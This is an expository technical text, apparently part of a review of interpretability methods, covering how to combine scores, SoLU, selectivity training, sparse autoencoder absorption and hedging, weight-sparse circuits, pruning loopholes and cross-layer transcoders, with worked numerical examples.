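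Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the result depends on the scale of each score. Suppose a random baseline gets 0.4 for faithfulness, and the researcher rescales the faithfulness scores so the baseline gets 0 and a perfect result still gets 1. A's score becomes 0.17 and B's becomes 0.50. With equal weights, A now averages 0.53 and B 0.55, so B wins.

Rescaling each score so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1 is riskier still, because a third option can then change which of the other two ranks higher, even if it is worse than both on both scores. If such an option, C, scores 0 for monosemanticity and 0.4 for faithfulness, A's rescaled scores average 0.67 and B's average 0.83. If C scores 0.5 and 0 instead, A's average 0.86 and B's average 0.63.

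Weights are easiest to defend when they are based on the intended use. With enough data on a task, researchers could estimate how much each score contributes to predicting success, much as statisticians weight a cost-of-living index by what households buy. Those weights would apply only to that task and audience. Anyone who publishes a combined score should also publish the separate scores and the range of weights for which its ranking holds.

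### Reporting the options that nothing beats

Researchers can avoid weighting the scores by reporting every option that no other option beats. One option beats another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The unbeaten options form the Pareto frontier, which is a trade-off curve on a graph of two scores. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend comparing explanations this way on accuracy and simplicity, once researchers agree on how to measure simplicity.

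A frontier can include good compromises that no weighted average would select. Suppose dictionary D scores 0.72 for monosemanticity and 0.58 for faithfulness. Dictionary A is less faithful and dictionary B is less monosemantic, so neither beats D on both properties. But whatever the weights, either A or B has a higher average than D. Someone who needs at least 0.7 for monosemanticity and 0.55 for faithfulness would still have to choose D, because only D meets both requirements.

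Which options are on the frontier depends on which scores are counted. In the table of proofs above, the sub-cubic proof is shorter than the low-rank attention proof and guarantees higher accuracy. If unexplained dimensions are also counted, the sub-cubic proof is no longer better on every score, because the low-rank proof leaves only half as many dimensions unexplained.

Adding scores tends to make the frontier less selective. With 20 dictionaries and two unrelated scores, an average of 3.6 dictionaries would be on the frontier. With eight unrelated scores, as many as SAEBench uses, the average would be at least 18, so almost no dictionaries would be ruled out. Real scores are often correlated, which usually makes the frontier smaller. Researchers should still leave out scores that are irrelevant to their purpose or don't distinguish a trained model from a random baseline. They should also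 treat differences within the noise as ties, or a dictionary could stay on the frontier because of one lucky result.

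## Training for sparse activations

Scoring a finished network leaves it unchanged, but training a network or a dictionary to improve a score risks raising the score without improving interpretability (Goodhart's law). The property most often trained for is sparsity, meaning that only a few units are active on any one input.

Sparsity is convenient to train for because the training procedure needs only the sizes of the activations, which it can compute at every step. An autointerp score requires a language model to read and describe text, and class selectivity requires labelled data. Sparsity can also be expected to make units easier to interpret, because most concepts are absent from most inputs, so a unit that represents one concept should usually be inactive. Earlier work on sparse coding, which neuroscientists used as a model of the visual cortex, had also produced units that were easy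 to interpret.

The reverse doesn't follow, though, because a unit for several even rarer concepts can be silent just as often.

### The softmax linear unit

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make neurons monosemantic by changing the function that the neurons apply. Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger numbers. The softmax linear unit (SoLU) multiplies each neuron's input by its share:

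SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

| Inputs to four neurons | Outputs |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

A concept represented by its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a concept spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. This favors aligning concepts with neurons.

On its own, the change made language models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. The team then added a layer normalization after the SoLU, subtracting the mean of the outputs and dividing by their standard deviation, and the models performed as well as ordinary ones.

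The normalization can also undo the SoLU's effect. If a concept is spread over four neurons as (1, −1, 1, −1), the SoLU shrinks this to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), and the normalization then scales and shifts it back to exactly (1, −1, 1, −1). Concepts in superposition can therefore have small activations after the SoLU but still reach later layers at full size.

To measure interpretability, members of the team looked at about 20 passages on which a neuron fired strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they found one for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary neurons. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the shares were 42% and 33%. With only 60 neurons from each model, the 9-point gap could easily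 be chance. In a 16-layer model with the extra normalization but no SoLU, the share was about halfway between those of the SoLU and ordinary models, so SoLU may not account for all of the improvement.

The evaluators saw activations from before the normalization, where the suppressed concepts are hard to notice. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Many more of the weak activations were unrelated to either word after the normalization than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but its result is what we would expect if other concepts were passing through.

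Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that SoLU may make some concepts easier to find by hiding others. They later added the caveat that their measure shows only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it fires strongly. They had hoped this would indicate whether the neuron was monosemantic in general, but further experiments made them doubt that it does, especially when researchers optimize for monosemantic strong activations. This is a clear case of Goodhart's law and of disguised complexity, since the remaining superposition was in the weak activations that the measure left out.

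### Training for and against class selectivity

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained image classifiers with an objective that included the average class selectivity index multiplied by a constant. The sign of the constant determined whether training rewarded or penalized selectivity.

In ResNet18, trained on small photographs, the average selectivity index was 0.35 without intervention, and accuracy was 51.6%. Lowering the index to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6%. At 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without intervention, and it fell when selectivity dropped further. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting, and to about 25% at a strong one. On an easier data set, a similar network lost only about 2 points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20.

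A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading each class over several units and stay just as selective along directions that the index doesn't measure. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. So the penalty mostly worked as intended. Few studies of interpretability scores include such a check, though it is a good way to look for disguised complexity.

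These results are about class selectivity, and a unit can be monosemantic without being selective for a class. A unit that detects only vertical edges is monosemantic, but its class selectivity index is close to 0 because every class of photograph contains vertical edges. Forcing such units to respond to a single class could greatly harm the network's performance. This probably doesn't fully explain the results, because they were similar when Leavitt and Morcos applied the reward or penalty only to the last three layers, where units could more plausibly represent whole classes.

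### The dispute over monosemantic neurons

Researchers have since disagreed about whether training should encourage or inhibit monosemantic neurons. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, argued for inhibiting them. They noted that such neurons seem to be rarer in larger models, and suggested that this is part of why larger models perform better. Their score for a neuron on one input is

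(activation − mean activation)² / variance

Their first attempts to inhibit high-scoring neurons failed because they could make the neurons respond more strongly. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 7 on pictures of cats and a mean activation of 1. Subtracting 6 during training gives later layers the uninformative value 1. If the network would do better with a higher value, training raises the neuron's own activation, for example from 7 to 8. The researchers fixed this by reversing the sign of the activation before adding a constant, so that training toward a higher value lowers the activation from 7 to 6.

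The corrected method raised the average score of BERT, a language model from 2018, from 79.6 to 80.2 on a set of language tasks, or to 80.5 with tuning. On photographs, it made almost no difference, and the uncorrected method, which increased the neurons' monosemanticity scores, came within 0.1 points of it. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether monosemanticity helps or harms performance.

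A follow-up, *Learning Towards Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2025), applied a penalty on the score while training Pythia language models from scratch. Accuracy on three sets of questions rose by a relative 2% or so. The largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, and training stopped after a tenth of the usual number of steps. On one of the three sets, made up mostly of four-option questions, every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

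Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argued the opposite in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*. They found no consistent relationship between monosemanticity and size in GPT-2 models. They then trained Llama models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with a penalty that made activations less correlated. The share of answers that GPT-3.5 judged acceptable on a toxicity test rose from 44% to 56% for one model and from 30% to 43% for another. For a newer model it rose only from 56% to 57%.

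Both results could be right, because neither side measured monosemanticity directly. If a neuron's activation is 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, its score in *Learning from Emergence* is 0.99² / 0.0099, or 99, whenever it fires, whether those inputs contain one concept or five. The follow-up showed that the score separates known monosemantic neurons from randomly chosen ones, but didn't show that it separates them from neurons that fire just as rarely on several concepts.

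Yan and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how much a layer's activations differ between inputs. Rotating all the activations doesn't change this measure, but it can turn monosemantic neurons into polysemantic ones. The first group inhibited rare, strong activations, while Yan and colleagues encouraged the model to make its representations of different inputs less similar. These are therefore different interventions, and a network could benefit from both.

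*Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a different argument for monosemantic features. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each of three frozen image representations: an ordinary one, an SAE's latents, and one from a network trained to have only non-negative outputs, which makes them sparse.

| Training labels on ImageNet-100 | Ordinary | SAE | Non-negative |
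|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 90% randomly changed | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

The sparse representations were much more robust to wrong labels than the ordinary representation, and they performed almost as well when the labels were right. But they differed from it in both sparsity and monosemanticity, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

### How a dictionary absorbs a concept

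SAEs avoid most of this dispute because researchers usually train them on an already trained network without changing it. But an SAE can also meet its sparsity target in unintended ways. One is absorption, in which a latent for a general concept stops firing on some cases because more specific latents cover them.

Suppose a model represents "starts with L" by a direction g and "lion" by a direction l, each of length one and at right angles to the other. Suppose also that "lion" makes up 10% of the words that start with L. The activation is g + l for "lion" and g for the other words. A dictionary can describe this in two ways:

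| | Separate latents | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the general latent | g | g |
| Direction of the lion latent | l | g + l |
| Active on "lion" | both | lion latent only |
| Active on other L words | general latent | general latent |
| Mean L0 on L words | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Recall of the general latent | 100% | 90% |

The absorbed dictionary is sparser and reconstructs the activations just as well, so training favors it. The general latent does not fire on "lion" if its encoder simply measures g minus l, which gives 1 − 1 = 0. It still never fires on a word that starts with another letter, so its precision stays at 100% and its strongest activations look perfect.

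Training can reach this solution gradually. Shi and colleagues show that the penalty on activation sizes falls steadily as the lion latent takes over more of g, while the reconstruction stays exact at every step. Their decoder directions can have any length. If each must have length one, as is usual, the lion latent's activation has to grow from 1 to 1.41, but the average penalty on L words still falls from 1.1 to 1.04. Designs such as TopK fix the number of active latents instead of penalizing activation sizes, but absorption still lets another latent be active. The two directions in the example are at right angles, so it doesn't involve superposition, and a model with more dimensions would have the same problem.

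Someone who knew exactly what each latent contained could read the absorbed dictionary correctly, but relying on the general latent causes errors. For example, switching it off to remove first-letter information leaves that information in place for "lion". Similarly, a monitor based on a deception latent could miss one common kind of deception entirely, even if all its alarms were correct.

### How often absorption happens

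*A is for Absorption* (2024) measures absorption in public SAEs for Gemma models, using the first letters of words. It first finds the latents that represent a letter, starting with the one that best identifies it and then adding more. If a second latent makes identification much more accurate, the dictionary has split the letter between them. If only the first latent were counted, words covered by the second would look like absorption. The absorption rate is then based on words that the letter's latents miss and another latent covers.

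The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs, and Shi and colleagues report a highest average of about 35%. In one case they describe, a latent for words beginning with S identified them well overall but did not fire on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. Setting the "short" latent to zero lowered the model's score for the right letter, relative to the average for wrong ones, by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by more than 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed only the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent, which is good evidence that this latent had absorbed the information about the first letter.

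The overall rates are less certain because they depend on three hand-set thresholds, and nobody has reported how often the method finds absorption where there is none. The method also requires a single absorbing latent to dominate, so it may miss cases in which several latents absorb the feature together. The evidence from language models covers only spelling, where labels are unusually easy to check because anyone can see which letter a word starts with. For a concept such as deception, a latent's failure to activate on an example could always mean that the researcher mislabelled the example.

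Splitting can have the same cause as absorption. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two. So if a wider dictionary divides a concept into many narrow latents, that does not prove the model makes those distinctions.

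### Hedging and the wrong L0

One response to absorption is to use a smaller dictionary, which has less room for latents as specific as "lion". *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this causes a different problem. When a dictionary has too few latents for all the concepts, a latent for one concept also takes in part of any correlated concept that has no latent.

Suppose the dictionary in the lion example has room for only one latent. It could point exactly along g, or along g + t × l, where t is the amount of "lion" mixed in. If the latent reads and writes along the same direction, the average squared error on L words is

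1.1 − [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 + t)²] / (1 + t²)

The pure latent, where t is 0, has an error of 0.100. The error is lowest, at 0.089, when t is about 0.11, so the best latent adds a little "lion" to every word that starts with L. If "lion" made up 20% of L words, the best t would be 0.24, close to the mixture of about a quarter that Chanin and colleagues found when they trained an SAE on such data.

A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here, because the mixed latent fires no more often than the pure one. It can help when two concepts are only weakly correlated and each also occurs alone, because mixing them makes the latent fire slightly more often. If two concepts tend to exclude each other, the latent includes a negative component of the missing one, and a stronger penalty again makes no difference.

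| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | pressure for sparsity | pressure for low reconstruction error |
| Relation between the concepts | one implies the other | any correlation |
| Latents available | one for each concept | one for only one of them |
| Gets worse in | wider dictionaries | narrower dictionaries |
| Effect on a latent | encoder and decoder change differently | both change in the same way |

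To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without the new latents. If an old latent had contained part of a concept that now had its own latent, its direction should have moved along the direction of the new one. They compared this movement with movement along random directions. Hedging was far worse in dictionaries with 4,096 or fewer latents, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried. Some of the measured effect could have another cause, because trained latents tend to point in directions that real activations use and random latents don't. Old latents might therefore move towards new ones more than towards random ones even without hedging.

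Setting L0 too low has a similar effect to using too few latents. If 40 concepts are typically present but only 20 latents can fire, the SAE reconstructs the activation better when each active latent covers parts of several correlated concepts. *Feature Hedging* found somewhat more hedging at very low L0 in one design, although dictionary width mattered much more. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later found that latents mix correlated concepts when L0 is too low and form less meaningful mixtures when it is too high. They concluded that many commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. A lower L0 is therefore not always better, even between two SAEs with the same reconstruction error.

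Shi and colleagues point out that a mixed SAE latent can describe the model correctly, because the model itself may merge correlated concepts. Deciding whether a mixed latent is correct requires evidence about the model, such as whether the model can use one concept without the other.

### What the remedies fix and what they cost

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, whose training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of its nested groups of latents.

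Suppose the general latent for L words is in the first group and the lion latent is in the second. With separate latents, the first group reconstructs g on "lion" and misses only l, so its average squared error on L words is 0.1 × 1, or 0.1. If the lion latent absorbs g, the first group reconstructs neither direction on "lion", and its error is 0.1 × 2, or 0.2. Absorption still makes the whole dictionary sparser, but it now doubles the first group's error.

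However, the first group is also a very narrow dictionary, so it hedges for the same reason as the single latent above. Mixing some "lion" into the general latent lowers the first group's error from 0.100 to 0.089. Matryoshka training therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging. Chanin and colleagues report that reweighting the groups in the loss can balance the two problems better but eliminates neither. The nesting also imposes a hierarchy in advance, so finding general and specific latents in a Matryoshka SAE doesn't show that the model organizes its concepts hierarchically. As the SAEBench results showed, the design reconstructs activations less well than most others.

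Other changes also involve trade-offs:

| Change | What it improves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Wider dictionary | less hedging | more absorption and splitting |
| Higher L0 | less absorption | more latents to read, which may fire when their concepts are absent |
| Stronger sparsity penalty | less mixing of weakly correlated concepts | more absorption |
| TopK instead of a penalty | activations no longer shrink | absorption still frees places for other latents |
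| Training on the model's output | fewer latents for directions with no effect | in its pure form, different latents from each random seed |

The last row comes from work by Braun and colleagues, as described by Shi and colleagues. At one point in a model, the direction along which activations varied most had almost no effect on the output after the first word position. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents to represent it, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two. Wasting latents in this way is a different problem from absorption, and it isn't clear whether training to preserve the output also reduces absorption.

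A Matryoshka SAE with a moderate L0 is usually a sensible choice when the general latents matter, for example in a monitor. Someone who needs only one concept and has labelled examples can avoid both problems by training a classifier directly on the model's activations. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison on 500 concepts in which such supervised methods detected them better than SAE latents did.

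### Signs that a sparse unit is misleading

L0, reconstruction error and a latent's strongest activations don't reveal absorption, since all three look as good as before or better. The following checks are more useful:

- Measure recall on all inputs that contain the concept, and list the misses. If they are concentrated on a few common words, absorption is more likely than noise.
- Compare the latent's encoder and decoder directions. In the lion example, their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.71 with absorption. Hedging changes both directions alike, so this comparison can't detect it.
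- Ablate a specific latent and test for a general property. If removing "short" affects the model's knowledge of the first letter, the latent contains more than its description suggests.
- Add latents and continue training, alongside a copy without them. If the old directions move towards the new ones, they may have been hedging.
- Train SAEs at several levels of L0. A latent whose direction changes greatly between them is a poor basis for a claim about the model.

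Researchers studying a network trained to have sparse neurons should sample weak activations as well as strong ones, and look at the values that the next layer receives. In a SoLU model, those are the values after normalization.

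## Training and pruning for small circuits

Even if few of a network's units are active at once, each may be connected to thousands of others, which makes it hard to trace how they work together. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) therefore trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each unit has few connections. They then searched each model for the smallest circuit that could perform a given task. Their main measure of interpretability was the size of this circuit, so the search directly optimized that measure.

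### Small circuits in sparse models

The models learned to predict Python code. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The fraction they kept shrank from all the weights over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000. Each neuron in such a model has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

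The team wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find a circuit, they gave every node an on/off switch. Each node was much smaller than an attention head. It was either a single neuron or a single channel that an attention head or MLP uses to read, pass on or write information. Switching a node off fixed its activation at its average over the training data. The team searched for the switch settings that minimized the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. They reported the smallest circuit they found with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

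The sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense (ordinary) model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit and keeping the rest of the model severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient under this ablation.

Whether a circuit looks smaller can depend on whether nodes or edges are counted. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from a trained vision transformer, a model that processes images. The pruned models' circuits had 3.1 to 8.7 times fewer weights than the original model's, but more nodes on average. Gao and colleagues made their models sparse during training, so their circuits may not follow this pattern.

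The team also studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. In the circuit for closing strings, one neuron fires on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The circuit uses only 9 edges, although its four main components have 41 edges in total.

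Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If this is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is some of the best evidence in the paper for a faithful circuit, because the circuit predicted an unexpected failure of the unpruned model. The researchers only partly understood the third circuit, and they had chosen all three circuits because the circuits looked simple.

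Gao and colleagues estimate that the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Longer training improved predictions but generally made circuits larger. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better, but the team couldn't keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still described doing so as a challenge in November 2026.

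### Circuits that the model doesn't use

Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with small models trained on simple English stories. One task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. Another, a simplified version of indirect object identification, was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people. The third was to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. On the two pronoun tasks, sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

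Drori then tested whether the circuits were faithful, starting with a nonsense version of the first task in which the "right" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn this task, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the "right" word a probability of over 95%. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the score favours the real task. The number of possible circuits helps explain how the search could succeed. In a model with 10,000 nodes, for example, there are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 of them.

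Circuits for the real tasks also differed from the model's own computation. In one pronoun circuit, the only attention head attended equally to every word, although in the full model it attended strongly to the name. The circuit had no nodes for setting where the head attended. It did not need them because the nodes it kept for that head carried information almost only from names.

Other nodes had a different meaning in the pruned circuit than in the full model. In a punctuation circuit, one node distinguished questions from statements, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question. A person who labelled this node from the pruned circuit would have described it clearly but incorrectly.

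The most serious failure was on new inputs. Drori pruned for the second task using only prompts with one male and one female name, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the answer is "him". A circuit can solve all of these by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. If both names are male, the first method still gives "him", but the second gives "her".

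The full model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% of the time when they were the same, so it can't have relied only on the second method. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points and data orders, and 77 runs met the loss threshold. Many of those 77 produced circuits that gave the right answer near-zero probability on same-gender prompts, while the others behaved very differently on those prompts.

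### How pruning can exploit normalization

One loophole is the normalization at the end of the model, which rescales the final activation to a standard size before the model computes its output. If pruning shrinks the activation, the normalization enlarges whatever is left. Here is an invented example, with the strength of the signal for the right answer before and after dividing by the size of the activation:

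| | Signal before | Size used for scaling | Signal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.0 | 10 | 0.30 |
| Pruned circuit | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Pruned circuit, scale frozen | 0.3 | 10 | 0.03 |

The pruned circuit supplies a tenth of the original signal, but the signal that reaches the output is twice as strong. When Drori froze the scale, by dividing the circuit's activation by the size of the full model's activation on the same input, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger.

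Drori had also set deleted nodes to zero rather than to their averages, because this usually gave much smaller circuits. The same loophole probably explains part of the difference. Unlike a node set to zero, a node fixed at its average still contributes to the final activation. This keeps the activation large, and the circuit may have to counteract the contribution. In hindsight, Drori thought averages might have given more faithful circuits, although the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes.

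Freezing the scale made circuits from the larger of two models generalize better to same-gender prompts, but made circuits from the smaller model generalize worse. Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task, so unlucky settings could explain the worse generalization.

Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits weren't fully faithful. They thought ablation was unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because putting a network into unusual states should harm its performance much more often than improve it. This is a reasonable assumption for a circuit chosen without regard to its score. But they made 256 pruning runs for each model and task to find good settings, and a search on that scale can find the rare cases where an unusual state helps. Their method also rescales and shifts the pruned model's outputs to fit the task, and they weren't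 sure this step was justified.

Drori's conclusion was about the pruning method, so whether sparse training is worthwhile remains open. The comparison with dense models could still hold with a better method, since both kinds of model were pruned the same way. Testing this would require a pruning method that optimizes faithfulness as well as circuit size.

### Testing single weights on all the training data

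Researchers can study a sparse model without pruning it for a task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether a short description can identify when a single weight matters across ordinary training text. The rest of the model stays intact, so the test avoids the loopholes of deleting thousands of nodes at once.

The researchers first set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at the kind of place where the weight matters. For each function, the researchers restored the weight only at the places the function selected and called the share of the damage this undid the recovery. They then restored the weight only everywhere else and called the share this undid the inverse.

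Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only after the word "import" reduces the rise to 0.0001, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else instead reduces the rise only to 0.0009, so the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse, which is 0.9 here. A weight passed if it scored at least 0.75 with a function that picked out no more than half of all places. Without that limit, a function that picked out every place would get a perfect score.

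The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed in Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Drori's sparse and dense models, and the dense model Pythia-70m. For the last column, the researchers scored each function on ten new text samples and required a reliably high average.

| Model | Text used to write the function | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
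| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The last column is the safest to quote. The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any column. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects on the loss passed. Pass rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions, but sparse models always did better than dense ones.

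This is good evidence that sparse training makes some weights easier to interpret, including weights in the models whose pruned circuits had failed Drori's tests. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights still lack a reliable description. Some of them could have a clear role that descriptions this simple can't express, since most of the descriptions only list particular words or parts of words. The descriptions also cover only when each weight matters, not how the weights work together, which a circuit is meant to show.

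Using all the training data matters because a weight's size can be misleading. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calculated the direct effects of words and latents on one another in a one-layer model. The strongest direct link from "IN" was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the link could only make predictions worse. Removing the 70% of links with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01.

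### Cross-layer transcoders

Training a dictionary to describe a model can also hide steps of the model's computation, even though the model itself doesn't change. A transcoder, a relative of the SAE, reads an MLP's input and predicts its output using a small number of active latents. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs. If several layers strengthen the same concept, a single latent can represent it instead of one per layer, which makes circuits smaller.

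Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, showed that this freedom can turn a computation with two steps into one with a single step. They built a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. Its first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

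If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

A faithful description has one latent for each neuron. The two values in each pair differ on half of the 16 possible inputs, so one first-layer latent is active on average. The second-layer latent is active on a quarter of the inputs, so the average total is 1.25 active latents.

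A lookup table in the first layer is sparser. It has a latent for each of the 12 inputs on which at least one pair differs. The latent for a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1 is

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

This equals 4 − 3 = 1 on its own input and 0 on the other 15 inputs. The latent sets e and g to 1 in the first layer's output and i to 1 in the second layer's output.

| | Faithful description | Lookup table |
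|---|---|---|
| Latents | 5 | 12 |
| Average active in layer 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average active in layer 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Steps from the inputs to i | 2 | 1 |

The table has more latents but a lower L0, so a sparsity target favours the less faithful description, as with absorption. An ordinary transcoder, which describes each layer separately, could use the same 12 latents for the first layer, but it would still need a latent in the second.

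The cross-layer transcoder that Lange and colleagues trained learned a similar shortcut, with eight latents in the first layer and none active in the second. Four of the eight detected the four inputs for which the answer is true. The ordinary transcoder also reconstructed everything perfectly, but its second layer computed the answer from e, f, g and h, as the network does.

An intervention distinguishes the two descriptions. If a researcher sets e to 0 between the layers on the input above, the network's answer changes from 1 to 0, but the lookup table still gives 1. The network and the table can also disagree on unusual inputs, such as a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1, for which the network computes i = 1 and the table gives 0.

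Some designs also penalize the length of the directions a latent writes, but the usual formula adds only a small penalty for each extra layer. It treats all of a latent's directions as one long vector, so a latent that writes a direction of length one to each of four layers gets a penalty of √4 = 2, while four separate latents that each write to one layer would get a total penalty of 4. Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the lengths instead. They hadn't tested this, and a commenter who had tried it on the language model Qwen 3 saw little change in how active latents were distributed over the layers.

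### Evidence from real language models

In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Ordinary transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. The shortcut would produce this pattern, but so would concepts that really persist from the first layer onwards.

They also compared the ordinary and cross-layer transcoders' explanations of how the model Gemma-2-2B completes the text of a common software licence with the word "sell". The ordinary transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 other prompts. Changing the activation of these latents made the model predict "selling". The team found no similar latents in the cross-layer transcoder, whose circuit made the completion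 look like pure memorization.

The experiment with new prompts suggests that the verb latents describe something real in the model. It doesn't show that the ordinary transcoders describe the rest of the circuit correctly, and Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer account could be correct. An earlier toy example from Transformer Circuits Thread, using a network that computes absolute values, showed that ordinary transcoders can be unfaithful too.

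The prediction held only partly in a larger model. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B with 360 active latents to divide among 36 layers, an average of 10 per layer. The third layer got 13.8, although it was easy to reconstruct, while the last got 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to how easily early latents can write to later layers. But the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, also got 12 to 14 latents each, so the transcoder hadn't moved most of the computation to the early layers.

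Zhuo and colleagues also report that their circuits are more complete than those from other designs. Their measures of completeness depend on how much of a circuit runs through latents instead of unexplained error. The lookup table in the toy example leaves no error, so these measures wouldn't detect its missing step.

### Checks on a small circuit

Pruning a model for nonsense tasks, such as arbitrary pairings of names and words, gives a random baseline for circuit size. If these tasks need about 30 nodes, a 25-node circuit for a real task is weak evidence that the model contains that circuit. Researchers should try several pairings, because any one might happen to be easy.

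Freezing the normalization requires only one extra run of the full model on the same inputs. Reporting circuit size with and without frozen scales would show how much of the compactness depends on the loophole.

Repeated pruning runs show whether the data determine the circuit. Ideally, researchers vary the pruning settings as well as the random seed, and compare how the circuits behave on new inputs as well as which nodes they share. Node overlap alone can be misleading. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found that a dense and a sparse model seemed to use many of the same attention heads, but many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random.

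New inputs are most useful when they distinguish between methods that give the same results on the pruning set, as the same-gender prompts do. The circuit should match the full model on these inputs, including the model's mistakes. The equivalent test for a cross-layer transcoder blocks the information passing between two layers. If the model then fails but the transcoder's circuit predicts no change, the circuit has left out a step.

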